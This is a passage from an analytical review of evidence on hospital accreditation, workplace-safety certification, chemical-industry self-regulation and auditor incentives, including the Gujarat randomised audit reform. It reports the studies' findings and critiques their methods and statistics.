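The Joint Commission disputed the study in a statement, according to *The Joint Commission responds to study casting doubt on accreditation benefits* (Becker's ASC Review). Pellegrini (2019) makes the accreditors' case in more detail in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a column for the American College of Surgeons. The column carries a disclaimer that the views are the author's own.

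Pellegrini mainly objects that the hospitals were too different to compare. Of the state-surveyed hospitals, 93 percent had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. The Joint Commission accredited 216 major teaching hospitals, which treat many of the sickest patients. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size, teaching status, ownership and location, and compared hospitals within the same region. But because the state-surveyed group included no major teaching hospitals, adjustment can't show how one would perform under state inspection.

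The objection is much weaker for small hospitals. The study included 1,216 accredited and 987 state-surveyed hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, which is plenty for comparing hospitals of similar size. That comparison would have answered the critics better than more adjustment, although its results would not apply to large hospitals.

Pellegrini also points out that billing records don't show how ill patients were when they arrived. This is a weakness because, although Lam and colleagues adjusted for age, poverty and other illnesses, a mild heart attack and a severe one can look the same on a bill. If accredited hospitals took in sicker patients, the study would underestimate how well they did. But accredited hospitals probably had more money, which would make accreditation look better than it is, and nobody knows which bias was larger.

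The criticism of the surgical results is sound. Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds rarely perform four of the six operations, so the comparison depended heavily on hip replacements, which few patients die from. The finding of "no difference" in surgical deaths is therefore weak evidence about heart or lung surgery.

Pellegrini then uses the same data to argue that accreditation works. Applied to the more than 3 million medical patients in the study, the difference in death rates comes to 12,000 fewer deaths. The multiplication is right (0.4 percent of 3 million), but the confidence interval runs from about 3,000 to 24,000. The figure also covers all accredited hospitals, although Pellegrini attributes it to those accredited by the Joint Commission. More seriously, Pellegrini treats the difference as an effect of accreditation after insisting that the hospitals were too different for any valid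 comparison, and an invalid comparison can't show that accreditation saved 12,000 lives.

A better defence of accreditation is that the comparison hospitals were also inspected. Lam and colleagues say the state surveys were annual and unannounced, while the Joint Commission visited every 18 to 36 months. PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, a summary on a US government website, suggests that the two kinds of survey may have become similar in methods and effects. If so, the small difference in deaths doesn't show that either is useless. But the study does make it unlikely that private accreditation is far better than government inspection, at least for the small hospitals where the two groups overlap.

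Finally, Pellegrini objects that researchers should study the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. That is reasonable for finding out whether hospitals follow the standards, but patients and governments value the standards mostly because they expect them to prevent harm. If accreditation improves record-keeping but does not affect deaths, the public needs to know both.

Pellegrini also cites a Joint Commission review in which 135 of 170 articles (79 percent) favoured accreditation or certification. This count has the same problem as the tally in Hussein and colleagues, because many studies can agree with one another and still be biased. The review also comes from an organisation that sells accreditation.

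### Does it matter which accreditor a hospital uses?

American hospitals can choose their accreditor, so researchers can also compare accreditors. Lam and colleagues found similar death rates for medical patients at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission (10.1 percent) and at those accredited by its competitors (10.3 percent).

*Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, which visits every year and also requires certification to ISO 9001. The two groups differed significantly on only one of 24 measures, deaths from heart failure, which were lower at Joint Commission hospitals (11.1 percent against 11.7 percent). With 24 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, we would expect about one significant difference by chance, so this result needs confirmation before anyone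 uses it to choose an accreditor.

Kayfes covered only 97 hospitals and did not adjust for other differences between them, so it could have missed a modest advantage for either accreditor. It also cannot show whether accreditation itself helps, because every hospital in the study was accredited.

### Denmark and South Korea

*Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* (Lee, Chun and Lee, 2021) summarises a Danish study that compared hospitals that complied fully with the national accreditation programme's standards with hospitals that complied only partly. The study covered 80 diseases that often lead to death within 30 days of admission. The death rate was 4.14 percent at fully accredited hospitals and 4.28 percent at partially accredited ones. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, the odds of death were 17 percent lower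 at the fully accredited hospitals (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 28 percent).

Almost all of that advantage appears only after the adjustment, so the finding is reliable only if the researchers had good information on how ill the patients were. Even if the 17 percent is accurate, it may be due to good management rather than accreditation. The survey result could still help a patient choose a hospital.

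Other Danish research on steps of care shows how much a comparison group can matter. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* (Chun, Lee and Lee, 2020) cites before-and-after studies in which care for stroke, heart failure and ulcers improved after accreditation. But Lam and colleagues cite work by some of the same Danish researchers in which accreditation was not associated with larger improvements for those three conditions.

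Denmark began to phase out accreditation of its public hospitals in 2015 and replaced it with national quality goals. The government's main complaint was bureaucracy, and it wanted staff to spend less time documenting procedures and more on results for patients. The decision was a judgement about priorities and doesn't show whether accreditation had reduced deaths.

The two Korean papers come from the same three researchers, one of whom works for South Korea's accreditor. The 2021 paper covers 80,262 heart attack patients treated between 2010 and 2017. Within 30 days, 1.51 percent died at accredited hospitals and 3.29 percent at unaccredited ones. But accredited hospitals had twice as many doctors per bed and were more often in large cities. The odds of death were about 55 percent lower at accredited hospitals before adjustment and 15.5 percent lower after it. Since measured factors explain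 so much of the difference, unmeasured ones may well explain the rest. Lee and colleagues warn that their adjustment was not sufficient.

The 2020 paper compares death rates at 183 hospitals before and after they gained accreditation in 2014, rather than comparing different hospitals. From the three years before accreditation to the three years after, average death rates fell from 7.34 to 6.15 percent for heart attacks, from 4.64 to 3.80 percent for strokes caused by a blocked artery, and from 18.52 to 15.81 percent for strokes caused by bleeding.

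The yearly death rates for strokes caused by bleeding provide little evidence that accreditation helped. The rate had already fallen from 20.5 to 17.4 percent before accreditation, and it was 17.3 percent the year after. The heart attack figures are more promising. The death rate was nearly flat before accreditation, then fell from 7.3 to 5.6 percent within two years and rose to 6.3 percent in the third. But there was no comparison group, so better drugs or faster ambulances could explain the drop.

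The paper also reports that hospitals meeting the accreditor's patient care criteria had 84 percent lower odds of death from heart attacks than hospitals that did not. An effect that large is hard to believe, and the confidence interval runs from 24 to 96 percent.

The 2020 paper gives a death rate for heart attacks of 6 to 7 percent, while the 2021 paper gives 1.5 percent at accredited hospitals. The 2021 figure covers only deaths after a patient's first recorded heart attack, which may explain part of the gap, but a fourfold difference is still a good reason not to rely on either figure.

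### Costs and staff stress

The direct cost of accreditation is small compared with a hospital's budget. Vuohijoki and colleagues report an Australian estimate of 0.03 to 0.6 percent of operating costs a year, with smaller hospitals paying a larger share. In Belgium, a first accreditation cost about €880 per bed, or roughly €264,000 for a 300-bed hospital, and hospitals hired the equivalent of 3.8 extra full-time staff to manage it. The second cycle cost about €223 per bed. Most of the money went on consultants and infrastructure.

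These figures probably leave out much of the time that doctors and nurses spend preparing, which may be the larger cost. But the Jordanian study estimated that accreditation saved two private hospitals a total of $593,000 over three years, partly because fewer staff left and fewer patients had to return to intensive care. Two hospitals are too few to show that accreditation usually pays for itself.

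The evidence on stress is more consistent. All four studies of job stress that Hussein and colleagues discuss found that health workers felt more of it in connection with accreditation. In one, nurses were more anxious and depressed while they prepared for the survey, but their sleep and job satisfaction improved afterwards. Some of the harm may therefore be temporary, although it could return with every survey.

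### What the evidence supports for each outcome

Accreditation probably makes hospitals comply more with the standards that the accreditor checks. The South African trial and the larger American study both support this, and they have different weaknesses. There is less reason to think that hospitals also improve in areas that nobody checks.

Hussein and colleagues found that stays were consistently shorter at accredited hospitals, but other evidence is mixed. In the 2021 Korean paper, stays at accredited hospitals were shorter before adjustment and longer after it. Lam and colleagues report shorter stays at fully accredited Danish hospitals, while Lee and colleagues report no difference, with averages of 4.51 and 4.54 days. Adjustment for differences between patients might explain the conflict. Even a real reduction would mainly show greater efficiency, since a hospital can shorten stays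 by treating patients better or by sending them home too early.

A small reduction in deaths from accreditation is plausible but unproven. The studies that found lower death rates compared hospitals that differed in many other ways, or had no comparison group. Research on unannounced accreditation surveys of American hospitals found that deaths fell during the week of the visit and then returned to their usual level. This suggests that hospitals can do better while surveyors are present, but not that they sustain the improvement.

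Studies conflict on whether accreditation reduces infections, and they don't justify a conclusion in either direction. Infections fell at a Saudi hospital as it pursued accreditation, but the English inspections did not speed up a decline that had already begun. The infection studies in Hussein and colleagues also contradict one another.

**Readmissions.** Most studies found no relationship between accreditation and the share of patients who return to hospital within 30 days. Lam and colleagues found a slightly lower rate for medical patients at accredited hospitals (22.4 percent against 23.2 percent), a difference that met their stricter threshold for significance. They found no significant difference for surgical patients. In the unadjusted Danish figures, the rate was higher at fully accredited hospitals (13.7 percent) than at partially accredited ones (12.7 percent). Readmission is also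 an awkward measure of safety, because a hospital that keeps more very ill patients alive has more patients who may need to come back.

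## Certified management systems in factories and chemical plants

Factory certifiers usually have a narrower task than hospital accreditors, who look at least partly at how staff treat patients. Factory certifiers check that managers have a system for finding and controlling hazards, and a factory with a poor injury record can still pass.

### What the certificate covers

For two decades the main international standard for workplace safety was OHSAS 18001, which the British Standards Institution published in 1999. To earn the certificate, a company must identify its hazards, assess the risks, set up controls and measure how well they work. It does not have to reach any particular level of safety, as Martin Cottam, chair of ISO's workplace safety committee, acknowledges in *ISO 45001* (2022), an interview published by the certifier LRQA.

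A newer standard, ISO 45001, has replaced OHSAS 18001. Companies had three years to switch before the older standard lapsed in 2021, according to OSHwiki, the EU workplace safety agency's online encyclopedia. The studies below all concern the older standard. Cottam calls the two very similar, but said in 2022 that any extra benefit from the new one was still speculative.

*OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) sets out two competing theories of what a certificate does. One is that companies want it mainly to please customers. Apple, Cisco and Tata Motors have all asked suppliers for safety certification, and a supplier could win their business without changing anything on the shop floor. The other is that certification makes managers measure and control their processes more closely, and that regular visits from an outside assessor make backsliding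 less likely. Lo and colleagues favour the second theory, because safety, productivity and profits all improved at 211 listed American manufacturers after certification. But they point out that most firms already had some system for managing safety, so the benefit of a certified system depends on how good the old one was.

### Injuries at certified American workplaces

The best evidence for certification comes from Viswanathan and colleagues at Harvard and Duke universities. Ten large certifiers gave them the name, address and certification date of every American site they had certified to OHSAS 18001, just over 1,300 certifications. The researchers then looked for those sites in an injury survey that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics sends to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year and that private employers must answer by law. The study ended up with far fewer sites than certificates, probably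 because the survey reaches only a sample of workplaces. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* gives the number of sites as roughly 300.

The certifiers had a commercial interest in a good result, but they supplied only the list of certified sites. The injury counts came from the government's survey.

Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. In the working paper, each additional injury or illness was associated with 21 percent lower odds that a workplace would adopt the standard within two years. The odds were 36 percent lower for each additional case serious enough to keep someone off work. If these reductions compound, a plant with three more injuries than an otherwise similar one had about half the odds of adopting the standard (0.79³ ≈ 0.49).

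The study matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. Certification reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20 percent, and cases in which the employer moved the worker to another job or restricted their duties by an estimated 24 percent. Cottam describes the evidence on the most severe cases as "rather imprecise", so the study provides better evidence about ordinary injuries than about the most serious ones.

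Like any difference-in-differences estimate, the 20 percent figure assumes that certified and uncertified workplaces would have followed parallel trends without certification. Michael Toffel, one of the researchers, says in BSI's report that they looked at each workplace's record for several years before and after certification. That makes it less likely that one lucky year produced the result.

The estimate also assumes that certification did not change how completely employers recorded injuries or lead them to shift dangerous work to contractors whose injuries appear in another company's records.

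Studies from other countries give several reasons to doubt that health and safety management systems make workplaces safer, although *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), by Bureau Veritas, another certifier, claims that the research "eliminates all doubt".

### Denmark, Spain and Iran

The Danish study described earlier, by Dyreborg and colleagues, found almost the same gap in severe accidents before certification as after it. It also found no fall in reportable accidents overall.

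By a rough calculation, the Danish figures are consistent with a modest benefit but not quite with the American result, a 20 percent cut in severe accidents. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2 to 24 percent for the earlier gap and from 3 to 25 percent for the later one. If the two estimates are independent, the change between them could be anything from a fall of about 17 percent to a rise of about 18 percent.

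*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a Spanish government survey in which interviewers asked managers at 5,147 firms about accidents over the previous two years. Certified firms averaged 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, and uncertified firms averaged 62. After the researchers adjusted for industry and firm size, certification was statistically significantly associated with fewer minor accidents, but certification, industry and size together explained less than 5 percent of the variation between firms.

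Certificates were also more common in dangerous industries. Across 51 branches of the economy, the share of certified firms had a correlation of about 0.6 with the rate of minor accidents, and about the same with the rate of serious ones. Within most industries, though, certified firms had fewer minor accidents than uncertified firms:

| Industry | Share of firms certified | Minor accidents per 1,000 employees, certified firms | Minor accidents per 1,000 employees, uncertified firms |
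|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 45% | 105 | 186 |
| Metal | 42% | 102 | 120 |
| Chemicals | 37% | 42 | 77 |
| Extraction and manufacturing | 37% | 96 | 64 |
| Finance and estate agencies | 38% | 25 | 29 |
| Public administration and education | 29% | 18 | 18 |

Only the differences for building and chemicals in this table were statistically significant. The certified firms in those industries were also larger, and larger firms tend to have fewer accidents per worker, so firm size may explain the differences rather than certification.

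Certified firms in the survey averaged 0.59 deaths per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.05 for uncertified firms. This is weak evidence that certified firms are deadlier. Each figure is an average of individual firms' rates, so one death at a firm with five workers counts as 200 per 1,000. Six such deaths among the 1,898 certified firms would be enough to produce their entire average. The paper's fatality figures are also inconsistent. It gives an overall rate of 1.341 for one group of service firms, but elsewhere gives rates of 0.013 for the certified firms in that group and zero for the uncertified ones.

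A larger problem is that the survey counts 37 percent of the sampled firms as certified. The sample deliberately overrepresented large firms, so the national share would be lower. But if even 6 percent of the 1.12 million firms that the survey represents had been certified, Spain would have had 67,000 certificates, more than the 56,251 that Lo and colleagues report for the whole world in 2009. Some managers probably had another kind of safety system or audit in mind when they answered. If so, the study's certified group includes many uncertified firms, which would tend to hide any real difference between the groups.

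*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017), the smallest of these studies, followed three certified and three uncertified Iranian manufacturers from 1999 to 2009. The injury rate fell significantly at only one of the certified companies, from an annual average of 15.9 per 100 employees before certification to 4.9 afterwards. But much of the improvement came before certification, as the rate had already dropped from 20.3 in 1999 to 9.4 in 2002, the year the company was certified. Preparing for the audit may have helped, or the company may have been improving for other reasons.

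The other two certified companies are too small for us to learn much from them. One recorded 26 injuries from the year of its certification to the end of the study. A 20 percent reduction would have prevented about six, which is close to the variation expected by chance.

### Why the results differ

The American and Spanish findings about who seeks certification can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. Viswanathan and colleagues found that, among similar workplaces, the safer ones were more likely to get certified, while Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues compared whole industries and found more certificates in the more dangerous ones. This would happen if customers put pressure on builders and metalworkers to get certified, and the best-run of them did so first.

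This can't be the full explanation, because Cottam mentions two earlier Spanish studies in which organisations that sought certification had worse accident rates than those that did not. If Spanish firms often apply after a bad year, their accidents will tend to fall afterwards even if certification does nothing (regression to the mean).

The American and Danish studies are harder to reconcile, since both used official records and matched comparison groups. Part of the explanation may be that the Danish study compared certification with government inspection rather than with no checks. Hendriksen, Jørgensen and Jørgensen explain in *Interaction between OHS regulation and OHS certification in Denmark* that a 2001 law gave certified Danish companies financial support and exempted them from an initial government inspection. In practice, certifiers took over the inspection of these companies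 unless someone reported an accident or a work-related illness.

The incentives also differed. A Danish company could get certified to obtain the subsidy or avoid the inspection. American companies had less reason to apply unless their managers or customers cared about safety. Companies that apply for that reason may be more likely to do what the standard requires instead of just keeping the documents (decoupling).

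Both studies suggest that a certified workplace is probably safer than average for its kind. It is much less certain that the certification process made it safer. The effect could plausibly be a fifth for keen American volunteers and near zero for Danish companies that an inspector would otherwise have visited.

### Responsible Care before outside certification

None of these studies can separate the effect of the standard from that of the outside auditor, because the companies adopted both together. The American chemical industry introduced its standard years before it required outside audits. Its trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, as public opinion of the industry worsened after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to join, but members did not need outside certification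 until 2005, so researchers could study the programme without the auditor.

The programme had ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to cut. Companies graded their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

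King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked toxic emissions at 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size and type. Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in the same line of business and then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half in those years, so without non-members for comparison, the programme could easily have looked like a success.

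Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied the same question using 3,278 plants and a better method of dealing with self-selection. Their instrumental variable method relies on the fact that a company joins on behalf of all its plants. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join. When it does, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants at non-member companies should then show the effect of membership.

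*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft of the same research by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, found no average reduction in pollution per employee from membership, and some versions of the analysis suggested an increase. The adjustments mattered a great deal, since before them members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was falling by 11.8 percent a year and non-members' by only 2.6 percent. The method also assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up its sister plants, which is questionable because a company could copy a new process from one plant to another.

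The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 percent. Simple matching gave a reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants, which would be about 15 percent of the same starting rate. The first method also produced a larger reduction for a subset of accidents (5.75 per 100 plants) than for all accidents. This could be right only if other accidents increased or the two estimates used different samples. The smaller matching estimate therefore seems safer.

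A pledge could plausibly reduce accidents but not pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its own staff, so managers have good reason to use any advice that helps prevent one. Routine emissions mostly harm people outside the company.

### Responsible Care after outside certification

King and Lenox suspected that Responsible Care needed penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They pointed to the nuclear industry's peer reviews, which had the backing of a government regulator, and hoped that outside verification would strengthen the program. Two later studies compared members with non-members before and after certification became mandatory in 2005.

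*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both results held after accounting for the fact that companies chose whether to join the programme.

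The accident study could easily have missed a useful reduction in accidents. The figures in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran imply a starting rate of about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year. Detecting a one-fifth fall from that rate takes about 7,900 plant-years in each group, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Li and colleagues had 10,315 observations in total, divided between members and non-members and between the years before and after 2005. The pollution study is more informative because every plant that reports emissions provides a measurement each year, whereas most plants have no accidents to count.

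Timing could also have hidden a benefit. If members knew before 2005 that auditors were coming, some may have improved early, and those improvements would count as part of the "before" period.

Even so, Responsible Care comes closest here to testing whether a third party adds anything to a pledge, and neither study found that it did. One likely reason is that the original codes set no limit on emissions. Under such codes, an auditor can check that a company has a programme for reducing waste but cannot fail it for reducing very little. If the certifiers worked from similar requirements, they could have applied them correctly without lowering pollution.

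### What certification has to beat

A government's main alternative to certificates is its own inspectors. The Californian study described earlier (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that injuries fell by 9.4 percent after randomly assigned government inspections. The later trial of federal inspections estimated a reduction of roughly 5 to 9 percent per inspection. The 20 percent estimate from Viswanathan and colleagues looks much better than either of these.

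These figures aren't directly comparable, because the certified workplaces volunteered, whereas the Californian workplaces had no choice about being inspected. Companies that want to improve will probably get more out of a management system than companies that a government forces to adopt one. The evidence for inspections is also stronger, because the inspectors visited workplaces chosen at random.

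The percentages also don't show how many injuries each approach prevents. Suppose a certifier works with a safe plant that has 4 injuries a year, and an inspector visits a dangerous one that has 10. A 20 percent reduction at the first prevents 0.8 injuries, and a 9.4 percent reduction at the second prevents 0.94. Voluntary certification tends to attract the safer workplaces in an industry, so it may do least for the workers at greatest risk, whereas an inspectorate can choose to visit their workplaces first.

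*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found that enforcement, such as inspection, works more consistently than other measures but has smaller effects. A country could use certification for companies that want to improve and inspection for those that do not. Replacing inspections with certificates, as Denmark partly did, is risky because the American estimate of 20 percent comes from certified workplaces that were still subject to government safety inspection.

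To justify its cost, certification should also improve safety more than adopting the same standard without paying an outside auditor. Cottam concedes that the American study does not show which changes at the certified workplaces reduced injuries. If most of the benefit came from looking for hazards and fixing them, a company could get much of it by having a competent safety manager follow the standard.

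## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most audit markets, the organisation being audited chooses and pays its auditor. American hospitals buy accreditation under this auditee-pays model, and listed companies hire the accountants who check their books. Clothing brands, however, often pay for audits of their suppliers' factories, so Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) exaggerate slightly when they say in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they know of no exception to the model.

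Letting an organisation choose and pay its own auditor has practical advantages. The organisation that creates the risk pays for the check, the government spends very little, and a chemical plant can pick an auditor who knows chemistry. But an auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the customer, which makes the auditor less likely to report it.

### What an honest report costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor has ten clients, makes a profit of $1,000 a year from each, and expects each to stay for another five years. One client's emissions are over the legal limit. If the auditor reports this and the client leaves, the auditor loses $5,000. If it reports a pass, it keeps the client unless the regulator finds out and withdraws its licence, in which case it loses all ten clients, worth $50,000. Ignoring interest and any moral objection, a false pass is more profitable on average whenever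 the chance of detection is below 10 percent (5,000 ÷ 50,000).

An honest report may also put off other clients. If two more leave because they now think the auditor is too strict, the honest report costs the auditor $15,000, and a false pass is more profitable unless the chance of detection is at least 30 percent. For an auditor with only two clients, losing one costs half as much as losing its licence, so the chance of detection would have to be at least 50 percent. This is a concern in any industry with only a few companies to audit, such as frontier AI.

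If someone other than the client assigns the auditor, and the fee is the same whatever the report says, the auditor loses no income by reporting honestly. The auditor could still save money by inventing the readings. If proper measurements cost $800, a 2 percent chance of losing a $50,000 business is enough to deter this, because the expected loss is $1,000. With no chance of losing the business, the auditor would profit by inventing the readings. Taking the choice away from the client therefore makes it much easier to keep auditors honest, but someone still has to check their work.

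### Bribery, shopping and familiarity

Bribery is the crudest way to corrupt an audit. A plant pays the auditor to record a false reading, or the auditor demands money not to write a bad report. Both know the report is false.

Auditor shopping can produce a misleading result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose ten auditors would each judge a plant's safety plan honestly, and two of them would pass it. If the plant can learn their views in advance, it only has to find one of those two. Lenient auditors then gain business and strict ones lose it, although no auditor has changed its judgment.

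A close relationship with a client can also bias auditors without their noticing. Duflo and colleagues cite the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argue that people deeply involved in a client's interests can't judge the client impartially, however hard they try. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, add that auditors who return to the same site tend to look where they looked last time, and may form "cozy relationships" with its managers. Familiarity, as well as money, can lead to capture, an assessor's gradual drift towards serving those it assesses.

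Re-checks and penalties can deter bribery, because an auditor who takes a bribe knows what a re-check would find. They do less when an honest auditor has stopped noticing a fault. A new auditor may help more in that case. The direct remedy for auditor shopping is to stop the auditee from choosing its auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when the auditee no longer chooses its auditor comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1995 farmers there sued the state government over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which supported the experiment. In response, the state's High Court required highly polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported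 to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Plants that disclosed a price reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). At the prices plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

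Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reform at 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 plants into the reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised, and nothing from the plant.
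3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

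Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this could happen. The table shows approximate results for all pollutants combined.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the back-check | 56% | 62% |
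| Difference (false passes) | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely passed 29 percent of all readings. About 44 percent of readings were over the limit, so the auditors hid roughly two-thirds of the violations. They were worst on particulates, the dust and soot from factory boilers. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, while the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of their particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

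The reform cut false passes by about 80 percent, but auditors in the reformed system still reported 39 percent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

In the first year, 9 of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once, as did 15 of the 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reform. This makes it unlikely that the reform succeeded just by attracting more honest auditors. A more direct comparison, which subtracts each back-check from the matching audit reading, finds a difference in the same direction but is less certain (p = 0.12), partly because it uses far fewer readings.

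### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 of the plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28 percent.

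Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimated reduction in air pollution was small and could easily be due to chance. The overall figure depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap, because those plants had a history of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

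The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from plants that were far over it. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, since the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. Better information therefore reduced pollution mainly where a penalty was likely.

A plant could also avoid a more honest auditor by not submitting an audit. About 30 percent of plants in each group submitted none in the first year. Under the old system, the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to submit one. A regulator that assigns stricter auditors also has to penalise plants that don't submit audits, or the reform will miss some of the worst polluters.

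Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on reducing pollution, and produced benefits worth $7,300. They call these numbers "far from definitive" because they depend on rough estimates of the harm the pollution causes.

gulzar05 (2015), a blogger, objects that nobody needed an expensive trial to learn that independently chosen auditors are more honest than ones the plant picks. The post calls the old system a straw man and says that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. The direction of the result was indeed predictable. But the size of the problem was not, and nor was the finding that plants would respond by polluting less. The old system was also hardly a straw man, because its basic arrangement, in which the auditee hires and pays, is the usual one around the world.

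### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered, because every plant in the reformed group got all four. The researchers would have needed several groups to test the parts separately, and 473 plants were too few for that.

The parts probably depend on one another. If the plant still chose its auditor, the threat of back-checks would have to outweigh the business the auditor could win by being known as lenient. If a regulator assigned the auditor but let the fee fall below the cost of an audit, the auditor would have to cut corners. Without back-checks, the auditor might keep a higher fee as extra profit or secretly pass some of it back to the plant.

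Higher pay alone was probably not enough to stop auditors inventing readings. The reform paid them about 21,000 rupees more per audit than the old system had. But an auditor that switched from inventing readings to measuring everything would have spent about 26,000 rupees more on travel, sampling and laboratory work. Unless it feared detection, the average auditor therefore had a financial incentive to take the higher fee and keep inventing readings.

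Duflo and colleagues also have some separate evidence on the accuracy bonus. Pollution levels in the reformed group's audit reports had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Reported levels in the other group did not jump. They conclude that the bonus made auditors more accurate. That is plausible, but the researchers had also just shown the auditors how the bonus formula scored their first-year readings, and the mix of audit firms had changed. Either change could explain part of the jump.

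### Did Gujarat keep the reform?

Gujarat kept only part of the reform. In 2012 the regulator's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and on-site re-checks, but not the accuracy bonus. They needed the High Court's permission, so the first changes did not take effect until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and J-PAL says that the plant pays a fixed price. But 3ie reports that on-site re-checks had still not begun in 2019.

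The 80 percent reduction in false passes therefore supports a stronger scheme than the one Gujarat adopted. Under the version in place in 2019, auditors could not lose clients by reporting truthfully, but they could still save money by not taking measurements. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, two other Indian states, also considered the model but changed nothing. They had no existing system of outside auditors to reform.

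India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules. They call for random assignment but also refer to audits that project owners assign, so it is unclear how much choice companies will keep. The rules forbid auditors to have a financial interest in a project or audit their own earlier work. They leave the fees and how auditors are paid to later guidelines. In Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), Debadityo Sinha of the think tank Vidhi warns that the agency overseeing the auditors could itself become "pliant to industry or government pressures". The environment minister said in June 2026 that the process and rules were complete, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

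### Nearly 17,000 factory audits

Clothing, toy and electronics brands use private auditors to check whether their suppliers obey rules on child labour, wages, working hours and safety. Short and colleagues studied 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The study compared audits of the same factory at different times.

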